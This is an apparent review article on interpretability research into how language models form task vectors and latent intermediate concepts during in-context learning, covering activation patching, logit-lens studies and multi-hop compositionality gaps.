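Later examples tend to count more when attention between examples is blocked, but the two clear examples dominate when it isn't. The exact weights are hard to interpret because the examples' contributions are similar, so a fit can increase one weight and decrease another to compensate. But the heads' attention shows the same shift. In ten-shot prompts for this task with three clear examples, the clear ones received 61% of the attention to examples in the normal model and 32% when attention between examples was blocked, close to the 30% they would get from an even split.

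Part of this preference comes from the examples themselves, since the heads tended to favour clear examples over ambiguous ones in the same prompt even without contextualization. When the researchers replaced the ambiguous examples' keys with keys from clear ones, the preference disappeared. On tasks without ambiguous examples, contextualization instead spreads attention more evenly by reducing the extra weight on recent examples.

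Contextualization could improve the function vector by changing where the heads attend (query vectors and keys) or what they copy (values). To separate these effects, Wang and colleagues ran each prompt twice, once normally and once with attention between examples blocked. They paired the query vectors and keys from each run with the values from each run, which gave four function vectors. They measured the quality of each vector by the model's accuracy after injecting it.

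Suppose accuracy is 40% when the query vectors, keys and values all come from the blocked run, 60% when only the query vectors and keys are normal, 45% when only the values are normal, and 70% when all three are normal. Normal query vectors and keys add 20 points when the values come from the blocked run and 25 when the values are normal, an average of 22.5. Normal values add 5 points when the query vectors and keys come from the blocked run and 10 when those are normal, an average of 7.5. The two averages sum to the total gain of 30 points.

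The experiment covered 180 combinations of model, ambiguous task, number of shots and arrangement of examples. The pathway through query vectors and keys contributed at least 5 points in 146 of them, and the pathway through values did so in 56. In all but three of those 56, query vectors and keys also contributed at least 5 points. So contextualization mainly changes how much each example counts. Changes to the values sometimes improve the vector and sometimes make it worse. Contextualization matters less on ordinary tasks, where neither pathway reached 5 points in 48 of 90 combinations.

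Wang and colleagues also tested what shapes the query vector at the last token. They computed this vector from a prompt with demonstrations of an unrelated task and inserted it into the original run. On most ambiguous tasks, attention moved away from the clear examples and the function vector got worse. Replacing only the prompt's query input mostly reduced the total attention to examples, although for capitalisation the query input mattered more than the demonstrations. The demonstrations therefore usually help determine which of them receive attention. But they may not need to show the exact task, because in exploratory tests, demonstrations that only repeated each input or each output often produced query vectors that worked about as well.

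### How task representations form in training

Han, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence and Effectiveness of Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, tracked how task representations developed in a small 12-layer transformer. Each prompt contained pairs (x, y), where x was a list of 16 numbers divided into four fixed groups of four, and y was a weighted sum of the numbers in one group, plus noise. The latent concept was which group y depended on. The weights changed from prompt to prompt. A model that identifies the group has only four weights to work out, so it needs about four examples, while one that doesn't may need as many as 16. The model's error after each example therefore shows whether it is identifying the group.

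Early in training, the internal states for the four groups overlapped, and the model's errors resembled those of a method that considers all 16 numbers. Then the states for one group separated from the rest, and the model began to use the four-number method for that group. Later the states for all four groups separated, and the model used the four-number method for all of them. The researchers call the separation of states "task encoding" and the use of a suitable method for each group "task decoding", and they found that the two appeared together.

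Patching showed that as the groups' states separated during training, the model came to use the distinctions between them in its predictions. Halfway through training, replacing the layer-5 state with another group's average state made little difference to the error if the two groups' states still overlapped, but sharply increased it if they had separated. At the end of training, switching to any other group's average state increased the error.

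Separate representations are not always necessary, however. When groups shared some of their numbers, their states did not fully separate even at the end of training. Another model learned ordinary linear, sparse linear and one kind of nonlinear regression well, although its states for the three overlapped. Removing attention heads one at a time showed that it used many of the same heads for all three. A model may not need to distinguish tasks that it can solve with the same procedure.

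Han and colleagues tested language models on tasks with similar inputs, such as finding the first noun or the first adjective in a sentence, or applying AND or XOR to two binary numbers. They measured task decodability by taking the model's state just before the answer and checking whether most of its ten nearest neighbours came from the same task. Tasks with higher decodability generally had higher accuracy. In checkpoints from OLMo-7B's training, decodability and accuracy rose together, but more gradually than in the small model.

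Han and colleagues also fine-tuned either the first ten or the last ten layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They separately tried prompts that indicated the task more strongly.

| Change | Word-class decodability | Word-class accuracy | Binary decodability | Binary accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.68 | 25.5% | 0.43 | 26.2% |
| Fine-tuning first ten layers | 0.95 | 69.4% | 0.85 | 90.2% |
| Fine-tuning last ten layers | 0.68 | 33.9% | 0.43 | 66.3% |
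| More informative prompt | 0.97 | 34.4% | 0.90 | 57.2% |

Accuracy does not always track decodability in the table, although the researchers conclude that better encoding improves performance. The more informative prompt gave the highest decodability but only a modest gain in accuracy on word classes. Fine-tuning the last layers more than doubled accuracy on the binary tasks without changing decodability, because it leaves the middle layers, where decodability peaks, unchanged. A model can therefore represent which task it faces and still lack a good method for solving it.

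### Where in the prompt the vector appears

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, found that the task representation in Gemma 3 models does not build up steadily as the model reads more examples. Their prompts had several pairs of the form "Q: Germany A: Berlin", followed by a new question. They extracted states from the formatting tokens ("Q", "A", the colons and the line break) and inserted each into the same place in a prompt without examples.

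Only the state at the colon just before the answer reliably triggered the task, and it worked better when the model had seen more examples. States from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect on most tasks. Yet once the model had read one full example, linear probes could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from nearly all of these tokens. Differences in vocabulary explain part of this, but the probes also did well on a subset of tasks with shared vocabulary. The model thus holds information about the task through most of the prompt, but the representation that can trigger the task forms mostly at the final colon. Inserting a state from another token there sometimes restored part of the task, however.

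In experiments on latent concepts, the token position of a patch matters as much as its layer. If a patch fails because it was applied at the wrong token, the model could appear to have no task representation.

### What a single vector leaves out

Li and colleagues also found tasks where a single vector was not enough. When models had to count the colours or fruits in a list of three words, they improved with more demonstrations, but even after 32 demonstrations, the task vector recovered less than half of that accuracy. They suggest that counting requires the model to track intermediate results, which one state at one token may not capture.

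When a task required a different rule for each word in a list, the vector from the colon usually triggered only the first rule. Representations of the later rules appeared at the commas before the later answers, but inserting only the states from those commas did not restore the full task either. When all the words needed the same rule, the vector from the colon sometimes worked for the whole list.

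Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose a more general limit. They suggest that a task vector acts like one demonstration made by blending the real ones. Their argument starts from a simplified transformer without the exponential in the attention formula. If inputs and outputs are vectors, its best single-layer prediction has the form

prediction ∝ y₁(x₁ · x) + y₂(x₂ · x) + … + yₙ(xₙ · x)

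where x is the query and each pair (xᵢ, yᵢ) is a demonstration. With only one demonstration, the prediction is y₁(x₁ · x), which is always a multiple of y₁. This is a rank-one mapping, meaning that all its outputs lie along a single line.

Such a mapping cannot swap two arbitrary vectors. To swap a and A, it must turn a into A and A into a. Both are outputs, so they must lie on the same line, and A = ca for some number c. Since the mapping multiplies a by c, it also multiplies A by c, which gives c²a. This must equal a, so c is 1 or −1, and the mapping can only copy a vector or reverse its sign.

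Real language models are not linear, so Dong and colleagues tested the prediction on Llama-7B with tasks that go in both directions. For example, the model had to change lower-case letters to upper case and upper-case letters to lower case in the same prompt.

| Task | Vector, each direction separately | Vector, both directions | Ten demonstrations, both directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter case | 91%, 99% | 55% | 100% |
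| English and Italian | 78%, 74% | 47% | 70% |
| Singular and plural | 78%, 89% | 51% | 76% |
| Present and "-ing" form | 95%, 97% | 41% | 80% |
| Antonyms | – | 73% | 83% |
| Copying a letter | – | 98% | 100% |

The clearest failure is letter case, where the vector usually led to the right letter but the model didn't reliably choose the right case. The two exceptions, copying and antonyms, match the two kinds of task that the theory allows, if an antonym counts as a word vector with its sign reversed. A less mathematical explanation is that "give the opposite" is the same instruction for every word, while the letter task requires the model to check which group the query belongs to and choose a rule accordingly. The experiment shows that a single task vector handles such choices badly, but it doesn't establish that the linear theory is the reason.

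Other results from the same study complicate the comparison between a task vector and a single demonstration. On grammatical tasks in Llama-13B, a task vector alone gave 85% accuracy, compared with 56% for one real demonstration. If the vector acts like a demonstration, it is much more informative than a typical one, perhaps because it blends ten demonstrations. Dong and colleagues also gave the model several vectors, one at every arrow in a prompt that still contained demonstrations. With four demonstrations, accuracy on the two-way tasks was 67.2% without vectors, 70.4% with one and 72.5% with several. Adding vectors helped, as expected, but too little to suggest that the number of vectors is the main obstacle.

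In *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested small transformers that predict the value of a numerical function from examples. These models fail on prompts longer than those in their training, and injecting existing kinds of task vector did not restore their accuracy. The researchers instead built a separate vector for each layer, training a weight for every attention head to make the model's predictions as accurate as possible. This worked on both numerical and language tasks. But the training selects weights for their effect on the output, as distributed alignment search selects directions, so the weights may not match the way the model normally combines its heads.

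## Do models work out an intermediate concept the prompt never states?

A task vector can make a model name capitals, but the same vector is used for every query. It can't contain the country of one particular city, so the model has to get the country from the query. The Oshawa prompt comes from *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, which Guan Zhe Hong, Bhavya Vasudeva and colleagues posted as a preprint in June 2025 and published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They tested whether the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model first works out Canada from Oshawa, then Ottawa from Canada.

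### The puzzles

Each puzzle pairs one kind of input (cities, universities or famous landmarks) with one kind of answer (capitals or calling codes), which makes six tasks. The researchers generated the raw data with ChatGPT, then cleaned and extended it by hand. For each kind of input, they collected over 400 names, with at least ten from each of more than 40 countries.

ChatGPT sometimes added a city or region to a landmark's name. The researchers deleted these additions because mentioning a city makes a landmark puzzle partly a city puzzle. They couldn't always do this for universities, since some names, such as "University of California, Berkeley", contain a city. University and city prompts may therefore differ less than they seem to, so patching from landmark prompts into city prompts is a cleaner test.

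Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations (2, 4, 8, 16 or 20) and was high at 20. The model needed more demonstrations than it does for one-step tasks such as naming a country's capital, presumably because "Sydney, Canberra" fits more possible rules than "Australia, Canberra".

### Two heads that carry the country

Hong and colleagues used cross-type patching to look for the model's representation of the country. They copied a state from a calling-code prompt about EPFL into a prompt about capitals and tested whether this made the model favour Bern. They patched attention heads in pairs because Gemma 2's heads share their keys and values in pairs. This also tended to have a larger effect than patching single heads.

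Only a few of the model's 736 pairs of attention heads had a strong effect. The pair that stood out was heads 30 and 31 in layer 24, just past the middle of the network's layers (numbered 0 to 45). When the researchers copied this pair's output from prompts matching universities with calling codes into prompts matching cities with capitals, the capital of the university's country ranked in the model's top ten at least 73% of the time and first more than 40% of the time. Without the patch, that capital typically ranked in the hundreds or thousands.

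The 73% comes from the most successful experiment in the table below. Each experiment used at least 100 prompts, and in two of them the researchers also patched a second pair of heads, 22 and 23 in layer 35.

| Output copied from | Copied into | Layers patched | Copied country's capital in top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| University, calling code | City, capital | 24 | at least 73% |
| University, calling code | Landmark, capital | 24 | about 69% |
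| City, calling code | Landmark, capital | 24 | about 66% |
| City, calling code | University, capital | 24 and 35 | about 64% |
| Landmark, calling code | University, capital | 24 and 35 | about 59% |

University prompts were the hardest to change, even with two pairs patched, possibly because other heads still carried the original location from the universities' long names. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

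Patching also works from capitals to calling codes. When the researchers copied both pairs' outputs from city-to-capital prompts into university-to-calling-code prompts, the copied country's code ranked first about 60% of the time. The same figure would be more impressive for capitals, because the model's tokenizer splits numbers into single digits, according to the Gemma 2 technical report. If the ranking covers only the first token, as such rankings often do, the patch has to select one of nine digits instead of one word from the whole vocabulary.

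The layer-24 pair's output also clusters by country. Among prompts about Italy and Spain, two prompts about the same country produced similar vectors even when one paired landmarks with calling codes and the other paired cities with capitals, while prompts about different countries produced dissimilar vectors. As the number of shots grows, the cosine similarity between countries falls towards 0.2, an angle of about 78°, so the countries' directions are fairly close to perpendicular.

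These patches are less open to the interpretability illusion than patches of a single direction. They replace the heads' entire output with the output from a real prompt, so they don't involve searching for a direction that happens to produce the right result. The resulting combination of activations can still be unusual, because the patched heads represent one country while the rest of the network represents another.

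### Checks on the patch

Hong and colleagues measured how much probability the unpatched model gives to each kind of answer. If it gave the capital a high probability even on prompts that call for a calling code, the heads might simply be passing on "Bern", and the patch would be much weaker evidence. For a prompt that pairs cities with capitals and ends with Shanghai, for example, they compared the probabilities of Beijing and China's calling code. The model gave very little probability to answers of the wrong kind, and the two distributions were clearly separate.

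This makes it unlikely that the model was about to answer "Bern" in the university run. But the check only covers the end of the computation, and the vector was copied from the middle. The layer-24 heads could write both "Bern" and "41" into the residual stream, and later layers could suppress whichever one doesn't fit the demonstrations.

Doubling the copied output helped in some experiments but made little difference in others, and larger factors could reduce the effect. When the researchers patched from university prompts with capitals into city prompts with calling codes, the copied country's code came first about 50% of the time at a factor of 2, but just over 40% at a factor of 4. In another experiment, the decline began above 1.5. Scaling probably helps because the copied country has to outweigh the original one, which other heads still supply. The transfer doesn't require scaling,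 since the last four rows of the table all come from unscaled patches.

### Heads that carry the kind of answer

If layer 24 supplies Canada, another part of the model has to favour the capital over the calling code. To find that part, the researchers compared pairs of prompts with the same inputs, including the query, but different kinds of answer. The country is the same in both prompts, so a head that carries only the country should have no effect in this comparison. They ran this experiment only on landmark prompts because time and computing power were limited.

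Most of the head pairs with the largest effects come after layer 24. The researchers give four examples: one pair in layer 36, two in layer 41 and one in layer 45, the last layer. The output of these heads differs between capitals and calling codes, but it changes little with the kind of input, the query or the country. Their vectors also stayed close to the originals when the researchers shuffled the answers, so they seem to carry the type of answer, such as a capital, and not the rule that connects a landmark to a capital.

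The MLPs at the last token have weaker effects than the attention heads. The ones with a noticeable effect come after layer 24, and their outputs also cluster mainly by the kind of answer. They do not seem to contribute much to identifying the country.

### Where the two concepts meet

Hong and colleagues' measurements suggest that the deeper heads raise the scores of capitals in general. The researchers describe these heads as turning the country into a specific answer, but a head whose output is nearly the same for Italy and Spain is probably not producing "Rome" for one and "Madrid" for the other. Cosine similarity could still hide a small country-specific part of the output. If the heads only raise the scores of capitals in general, it is unclear which part of the model produces "Rome".

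The model might reach the answer by simple addition. Suppose the country vector raises the logits of "Ottawa", "Toronto" and "1" by 5 each, and the vector for the kind of answer raises "Ottawa", "Rome" and "Madrid" by 5 each. "Ottawa" gains 10 and every other word gains at most 5, so the model outputs "Ottawa" although no component has looked up the capital of Canada. Alternatively, an MLP after layer 24 could read both vectors and write "Ottawa". Both would be composition, since the answer depends on two separately represented concepts, but only the MLP would apply one function after another, as in g(f(x)).

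The weak effects of the MLPs give little support to addition, because cross-type patching tends to miss components that combine the country with something else. The researchers patched the MLPs from university prompts with calling codes as answers into city prompts with capitals as answers, and measured the effect on the capital of the copied country. An MLP that had already combined Switzerland with "calling code" would carry over 41, which would not make Bern more likely. The method is better at finding components that carry a country by itself. Patching the same MLPs between two prompts that both have capitals as answers would help, because a combining MLP should then carry over Bern.

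The researchers patched only the last token, so their results show at which layer the country reaches that token, but not where it first appears. Earlier layers could already have added Canada to the residual stream at "Oshawa". If so, the layer-24 heads, which the researchers call "bridge-resolving", only fetch the country and don't identify it.

The depth at which the intermediate concept appears is consistent with findings on a different task. In *Emergent Structured Representations Support*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied models that infer a concept from its context. They found a concept subspace that forms in the middle to late layers and keeps its structure across contexts. By intervening on this subspace, they showed that the models' predictions depend on it.

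### From 2 to 20 demonstrations

The layer-24 patch has little effect when the prompts contain only two demonstrations. In about 30% of cases, the capital of the copied country still ranks around 1,000th or worse after the patch. With 20 demonstrations, that capital reaches the top ten in almost three quarters of cases.

The vectors change less. With very few demonstrations, the pair's output already separates countries to some extent. As demonstrations are added, vectors for the same country become more similar, those for different countries become less similar, and the two ranges of similarity overlap less.

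Hong and colleagues conclude that the model represents the country early on but needs more demonstrations before it uses the country properly. This is plausible, but their experiment varies the number of demonstrations in two prompts at once, the one the vector is copied from and the one it is copied into. With only two demonstrations in each, the vector may represent the country too weakly, or the receiving prompt may not have established that the answer should be a capital. "Sydney, Canberra. Nantes, Paris" could be the start of a list of cities in no particular order.

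Copying the heads' output from a 20-shot prompt into a two-shot prompt, and vice versa, would distinguish between these explanations. If the receiving prompt is the problem, a clear representation of Canada from a 20-shot prompt should still fail to produce Ottawa in a two-shot prompt, while a faint one from a two-shot prompt should work well in a 20-shot prompt, perhaps after scaling. Research on task vectors gives some reason to expect this result, because the state that triggers a task also becomes more effective as the model reads more demonstrations.

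### A weaker circuit in a smaller model

The researchers ran the same puzzles on the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. Even with 20 demonstrations, its accuracy was much lower than the larger model's:

| Input | Capital | Calling code |
|---|---|---|
| City | 71.7% | 47.5% |
| University | 25.8% | 57.5% |
| Landmark | 66.7% | 23.3% |

Hong and colleagues also patched activations in the small model, taking them from prompts that paired universities with calling codes and inserting them into prompts that paired cities with capitals. Again only a few heads mattered, and the largest effects came from one pair in layer 15 and another in layer 22. The effects were much weaker than in the 27-billion-parameter model, and the heads' outputs clustered only roughly by country. They suggest that larger models may have more specialised components for handling concepts, and that this helps their accuracy.

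The small model's accuracies are hard to explain if it always goes from the input to the country and then from the country to the answer. The ratio of its accuracy on capitals to its accuracy on calling codes is about 1.5 for cities, 2.9 for landmarks and 0.45 for universities. If the model always took those two steps, and success at one didn't affect success at the other, accuracy would be the product of the two success rates, and the ratio would be the same for every kind of input.

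Some of this may happen because the model infers the wrong task. Given universities paired with capitals, it could follow the rule "the city where the university is", which fits any demonstration with a university in a capital but gives the wrong answer for most others. Calling codes don't allow that mistake, so it wouldn't explain why the model does so badly on calling codes for landmarks when it usually finds the right capital for them. The model may use different methods for different tasks, or its representation of the country may be good enough to select a capital but too noisy to select a code.

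A comparison of two models also can't show that size makes the difference. According to the Gemma 2 technical report, Google DeepMind trained the smaller model to imitate a larger model's predictions, and the 27-billion-parameter model to predict the next token of real text. Comparing several sizes trained the same way would be a better test.

### The same heads carry companies

In another set of puzzles, the unstated link is a company. A prompt might pair products with the founders of the companies that make them, or founders with the cities where their companies are headquartered. The researchers collected data on 36 well-known companies and removed products whose names contain the company's name, which ruled out most banks and credit cards.

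With 16 demonstrations, the 27-billion-parameter model was right 73.5% of the time when going from product to founder, 80.7% from product to headquarters and 88.6% from founder to headquarters. These figures may understate the model's ability. Some companies have had more than one headquarters, but the researchers accepted only the best-known one. They also suspect that the model sometimes confuses a founder with a famous product director.

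Cross-type patching worked here too, but less well than with countries. For example, the researchers copied states from prompts that pair products with founders into prompts that pair founders with headquarters, and looked for the headquarters of the copied company. They patched six pairs of heads together, 0.8% of all heads, in layers 22, 24, 28 and 35. The outputs of these 12 heads cluster by company, although individual heads separate companies less cleanly than the best pair separates countries.

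The six pairs include both pairs from the geography puzzles (heads 30 and 31 in layer 24, and heads 22 and 23 in layer 35). This is good evidence that the mechanism isn't specific to geography. The heads may carry whatever link the demonstrations make relevant, or a broad description of the query from which later layers extract the relevant part.

The mechanism also looks less compact than it does in geography, because it needs 12 heads. The preprint's abstract presents the results as evidence for "highly localized structures" in the model. The ICLR abstract lacks that phrase and concludes more generally that small and large models can disentangle and use latent concepts.

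### A country or a bundle of facts?

The patching results are consistent with either a vector that means "Switzerland" or one that contains a bundle of associated facts, such as Bern, the calling code 41, the Alps and the Swiss franc. Later layers would have to retrieve the capital if the vector only identified the country, but would only have to select it if the heads had already supplied those facts.

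The transfer rules out a vector that contains only the calling code, so it also rules out a purely direct route from EPFL to 41. It counts against a vector that contains only the country's main language too. "German-speaking" could help Bern into the top ten, but it wouldn't favor Bern over Berlin or Vienna. First place is therefore better evidence of a specific country than a place in the top ten, and the patch achieves first place in just over 40% of cases in the main experiment.

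The similarity maps are less helpful on this point, because Italy and Spain also differ in language. Germany and Austria, or Spain and Mexico, would be a stricter test. If the vectors for Vienna University and Salzburg were closer to each other than to those for German cities, language could not explain it.

Testing more kinds of answer would also help. The geography puzzles use only two, and a model could keep both in a small bundle. If the same copied vector also led to the right currency, head of government, national anthem and internet domain, depending on the demonstrations in the receiving prompt, the bundle would have to grow with each kind of answer. A compact representation of the country would then be the simpler explanation.

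Researchers could also test this by varying the layer where they add the vector. If the vector already contains "Bern", it should still favour Bern when added near the end of the network. If later layers have to look up the capital, the vector should lose its effect there, as function vectors do when Todd and colleagues add them in late layers.

A summary of the ICLR version on the site Paper Notes describes a small experiment outside the puzzles, in which researchers injected concept vectors into the model while it wrote open-ended text. The text shifted towards the chosen country and remained fluent, so the vectors aren't tied to the puzzle format. But a vector that encoded a bundle of facts about Switzerland should also make a model write about Switzerland, perhaps even more readily than one that encoded an abstract label.

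The vector may also have side effects, as did the features that Mueller and colleagues pushed. In the geography puzzles, there is fairly good evidence that the patch is selective in one respect, since it changes the country but often preserves the type of answer that the receiving prompt demonstrates. The researchers did not measure whether the patch also changes what the model represents about the query, such as whether it is a port, a university or a waterfall. If it does, the copied vector contains more than the country, even though the puzzle uses only the country.

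### Does the model need these heads?

A successful patch doesn't show that the model would fail without these heads. Even if the model normally relies on them, it could still reach Ottawa another way, such as through a stored association between the two cities.

Hong and colleagues had good reason to look for the heads by swapping outputs between prompts instead of removing components. But once they had found the heads, removing them would have been informative, especially if they had also removed other heads for comparison.

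*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* examines language models that read a random walk on a graph, a sequence of words in which each word is a neighbour of the one before. As a model reads, its representations of the words come to mirror the layout of the graph, and it predicts valid next steps. A much simpler rule can also produce valid steps without using this internal map: if B followed A earlier, predict B the next time A appears. Removing the attention heads that carry out this rule damaged performance substantially more than removing random heads. The map could therefore be a by-product of what these heads do, rather than what the model uses to choose its next step.

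The geography puzzles provide stronger evidence than an orderly map does, because changing the country vector changes the answer. A similar test would still be useful. A researcher could replace the output of the layer-24 pair with its average over many countries, and do the same to random pairs in nearby layers. Averaging removes the country information but keeps the output in a fairly normal range. If accuracy fell sharply only when the layer-24 pair was replaced, that would show that the model needs it.

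A small drop would be harder to interpret because the layer-35 pair might compensate. The researcher would then have to remove both pairs, and perhaps the others from the company puzzles. Analyzing famous and obscure cities separately would also help. If the model has stored direct associations for famous cities, it should still answer correctly for Sydney but start to fail on towns that rarely appear in the same text as their capital. The patching results average over all these cases, so they are compatible with a model that works out the intermediate concept for some queries and recalls the answer directly for others.

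### Beyond English and familiar countries

All the geography prompts are in English. Hong and colleagues note that a prompt's language may affect how the model recalls the country, so the mechanism might differ in other languages. Translation experiments by Dumas and colleagues give some reason to expect the same mechanism across languages. In those experiments, the researchers could change the concept a model expressed without changing the output language, or the reverse. If models represent "cat" in a form that several languages share, they may well do the same for Canada. But the concepts in those experiments were the meanings of words in the prompt, whereas the model has to recall Canada itself.

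The kind of concept probably matters more than the language. The researchers note that they tested only concepts people easily understand, such as countries, numbers and shapes. Demonstrations can also share relations that have no convenient name, and a model might represent these in a more scattered way, or not separately at all. A search for attention heads that carry a named country would probably miss these relations.

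Countries may also be unusually easy intermediate concepts, even among familiar ones. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues tested models on two-step questions, such as which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. They excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in the training text, and counted how often a model that knew both facts could combine them without writing down the intermediate one. The best models managed this 80% of the time when the intermediate fact was a country, but only 5% when it was a year.

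These questions state both steps, unlike the Oshawa prompt, but they suggest that Hong and colleagues chose a favourable case. Training text connects a city to its country in many ways, through addresses, news reports, maps and football teams, while a person's year of birth may appear in only a few sentences. The lower accuracy and less distinct heads in the company puzzles fit the same pattern. Repeating the experiment with years as the hidden link would show whether the layer-24 heads can carry those too, or whether the model has no representation of the year for them to carry.

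## When do models skip the intermediate step or fail to combine two facts?

The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model appears to identify the country as an intermediate step when it maps a landmark to a capital. In other models and tasks, the answer is sometimes correct with no sign of the intermediate concept, and sometimes wrong even though the model can recall both facts separately.

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied both cases with 18 tasks of the form g(f(x)). Three tasks translate a word's antonym, nine link two facts (such as a book's author and that author's birth year), four are arithmetic, one edits a word's spelling, and one rotates a colour's hue and names the result. The prompts don't mention f or g, so the model has to infer the task from the ten demonstrations.

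### The compositionality gap

The compositionality gap is the share of combined tasks a model gets wrong, among those whose steps it gets right separately. Suppose a model can name the writer of each of 60 books and give each writer's birth year. If it gives the right year for only 36 of the books when given just the title, the gap is 24/60, or 40%.

In the 3-billion-parameter version of Meta's open model Llama 3, the gap ranged from 20% to 100% depending on the task. Khandelwal and Pavlick then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each: translating an antonym into Spanish, adding 100 and doubling, naming the capital of a national park's country, and naming the birth year of a book's author.

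| Models compared | Gap in the first | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1 billion and 405 billion parameters | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion and 32 billion parameters | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini | 49% | 18% |

Larger models have smaller gaps, but the gap shrinks more slowly as size increases, and it does not shrink between Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters and the instruction-tuned version with 405 billion. The reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could write up to 2,000 tokens of intermediate text before answering, so their smaller gaps are not evidence that they combine facts better internally.

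Part of the gap comes from having to infer the task. A model given book titles paired with years might answer with the year of publication, even if it can name the author and the author's birth year. When Khandelwal and Pavlick added a short instruction, such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap shrank faster with model size, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama came much closer to closing it. So some of the larger models' errors on the original prompts were probably failures to infer the rule. A clear gap remained even with the instruction, so such failures can't explain all the errors.

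### Visible and invisible intermediates

Khandelwal and Pavlick studied how the 3-billion-parameter Llama reaches its correct answers using the logit lens, which converts a model's internal state into a ranking of words. They used only examples where the model got both the separate steps and the combined task right. They excluded six tasks that had fewer than ten such examples, which left twelve.

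When the task is to translate an antonym into Spanish, in nearly every example the antonym rises to a high rank in the middle layers, before the Spanish word does. The director's name almost never becomes visible before the year when the task is to give the birth year of a film's director. Khandelwal and Pavlick call the first pattern compositional and the second direct.

In 82% of examples, the intermediate value was either clearly visible, with a best reciprocal rank of at least 0.5 (first or second place), or clearly not, with one below 0.1 (worse than tenth place). The form of a task doesn't predict which of these patterns it shows. Adding 10 and then doubling is the same kind of calculation as adding 100 and then doubling, but their intermediate values are not equally visible. The researchers also looked for results from doing the steps in the other order, since a model could double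 x first and then add 20 or 200.

A visible intermediate value only weakly predicts success. Across tasks, its visibility accounts for 22% of the variation in accuracy (r² = 0.22). The model can do well without a visible intermediate. In several tasks, the intermediate was clearly visible even in examples where the final answer was wrong, so the model had apparently completed the first step but failed at the second.

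Patching gives some evidence that the two patterns reflect a real difference. In tasks about products and the companies that make them, copying a state from another prompt changed the answer more in examples where the company was visible than where it wasn't. But the effects were smaller than in the antonym tasks.

### When one shift is enough

Khandelwal and Pavlick explain the two patterns geometrically. If a single rule maps most inputs' embeddings close to their answers' vectors in the model's final matrix, the model may not need the intermediate value. The simplest such rule is a translation, which adds the same vector to every input. For example, if two inputs are at (1, 0) and (2, 1) and their answers are at (4, 2) and (5, 3), adding (3, 2) takes each input to its answer.

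The researchers fitted a rule to 100 examples of each task and used cosine similarity to measure how well it predicted the remaining answers. When the rule was a shift, the better it fitted, the less visible the intermediate value tended to be. This correlation had an r² of 0.65 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama and between 0.61 and 0.75 in four other models. The correlation was weaker for a more flexible rule that multiplies each input by a matrix, with an average r² of 0.53 across the five models.

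Twelve tasks are a small sample, and the three antonym tasks differ only in the output language. The result also depends on the method used to look for the intermediate value. With a Patchscope instead of the logit lens, the r² for the 3-billion-parameter Llama was only 0.30.

Part of the correlation may arise because the answers are years. The analysis represents each answer by its first token, and Llama 3 usually has single tokens only for numbers up to 999, so 1942 probably begins with the token "194". A rule that ignored the film and always pointed to the middle of the twentieth century could then score well, because the vectors for nearby decades are presumably similar. The model might also guess the decade from the age of the film and get the first token right without identifying the director.

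Another of the researchers' results fits this suspicion. How well a rule fits the second step alone, from director to birth year, predicts visibility fairly well (r² = 0.51), while the fit for the first step, from film to director, barely predicts it (r² = 0.02). Shuffling the answers among the inputs would be a simple check. The best-fitting shift is the average answer vector minus the average input vector, so shuffling doesn't change it. If this shift fit the shuffled pairs almost as well as the real ones, its good fit would come mostly from the kind of answer and not from matching each film with its own year.

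### The same task in Gemma and Llama

One of the twelve tasks is to name the capital of a landmark's country, as in some of the Gemma 2 puzzles. Khandelwal and Pavlick left out landmarks in capital cities, because a model could get those right by naming the landmark's own city. They don't cite this task as an example of either pattern, so it doesn't show whether Llama uses the country the way Gemma appears to.

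Even a clear difference between the two models would be hard to interpret. In *Latent Concept Disentanglement in Transformer-based Language Models*, the small Gemma 2 model, which is closer in size to the 3-billion-parameter Llama model, had only a weak version of the mechanism. The tests also measure different things. The logit lens measures whether a state promotes the word "Switzerland", but a state could pass the cross-type patching test by leading later layers to Bern without promoting that word.

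The same is true of the film directors that the logit lens does not detect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the lens relies on the assumption that a middle layer already uses the format of the last one, and *PatchLens* (2026) warns that information the model needs later may never appear as a top-ranked token. People's names may be especially hard to detect. Martin Scorsese would show up in the lens as a token like "Martin", but a model that is about to give a birth year does not need to prepare a first name as output. An antonym is a better candidate for detection because it is an ordinary word, close in meaning to the Spanish word that the model is about to write.

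"Direct" therefore describes what the researchers could detect. Cross-type patching would better test whether the model represents the director in a way they missed. A researcher could copy a state from a prompt that asks for the birth year of *Cape Fear*'s director into a prompt that pairs other films with their directors' birthplaces. If the model then answered "New York", where Scorsese was born, the state would have to contain more than a birth year.

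### Why knowing both facts may not be enough

It is hard to know which facts appeared together in a commercial language model's training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, avoided this problem by training an eight-layer transformer from scratch on an invented world. Each entity had 20 relations to other entities. The training data contained every single fact, but its two-step questions used only some of them. The researchers could then group new test questions by whether each fact had appeared in a two-step question during training.

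| First fact used in two-step training | Second fact used in two-step training | Result on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Perfect after long training |
| No | Yes | Improves later in training |
| Yes | No | Near chance |
| No | No | Near chance |

The model had learned all the single facts, so missing knowledge can't explain its failures, which depend on the second fact. Zhang and colleagues found that the model had usually computed the intermediate entity by layer 5. They then replaced that entity's state with one for the same entity taken from a different single fact. Early in training, the replacement usually made the answer wrong. Later, the answer often stayed correct, even when the new state came from a fact that had never appeared in a two-step question. The model had learned to represent an entity in much the same way whichever fact led to it, and its accuracy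 on the first two kinds of question rose at the same time.

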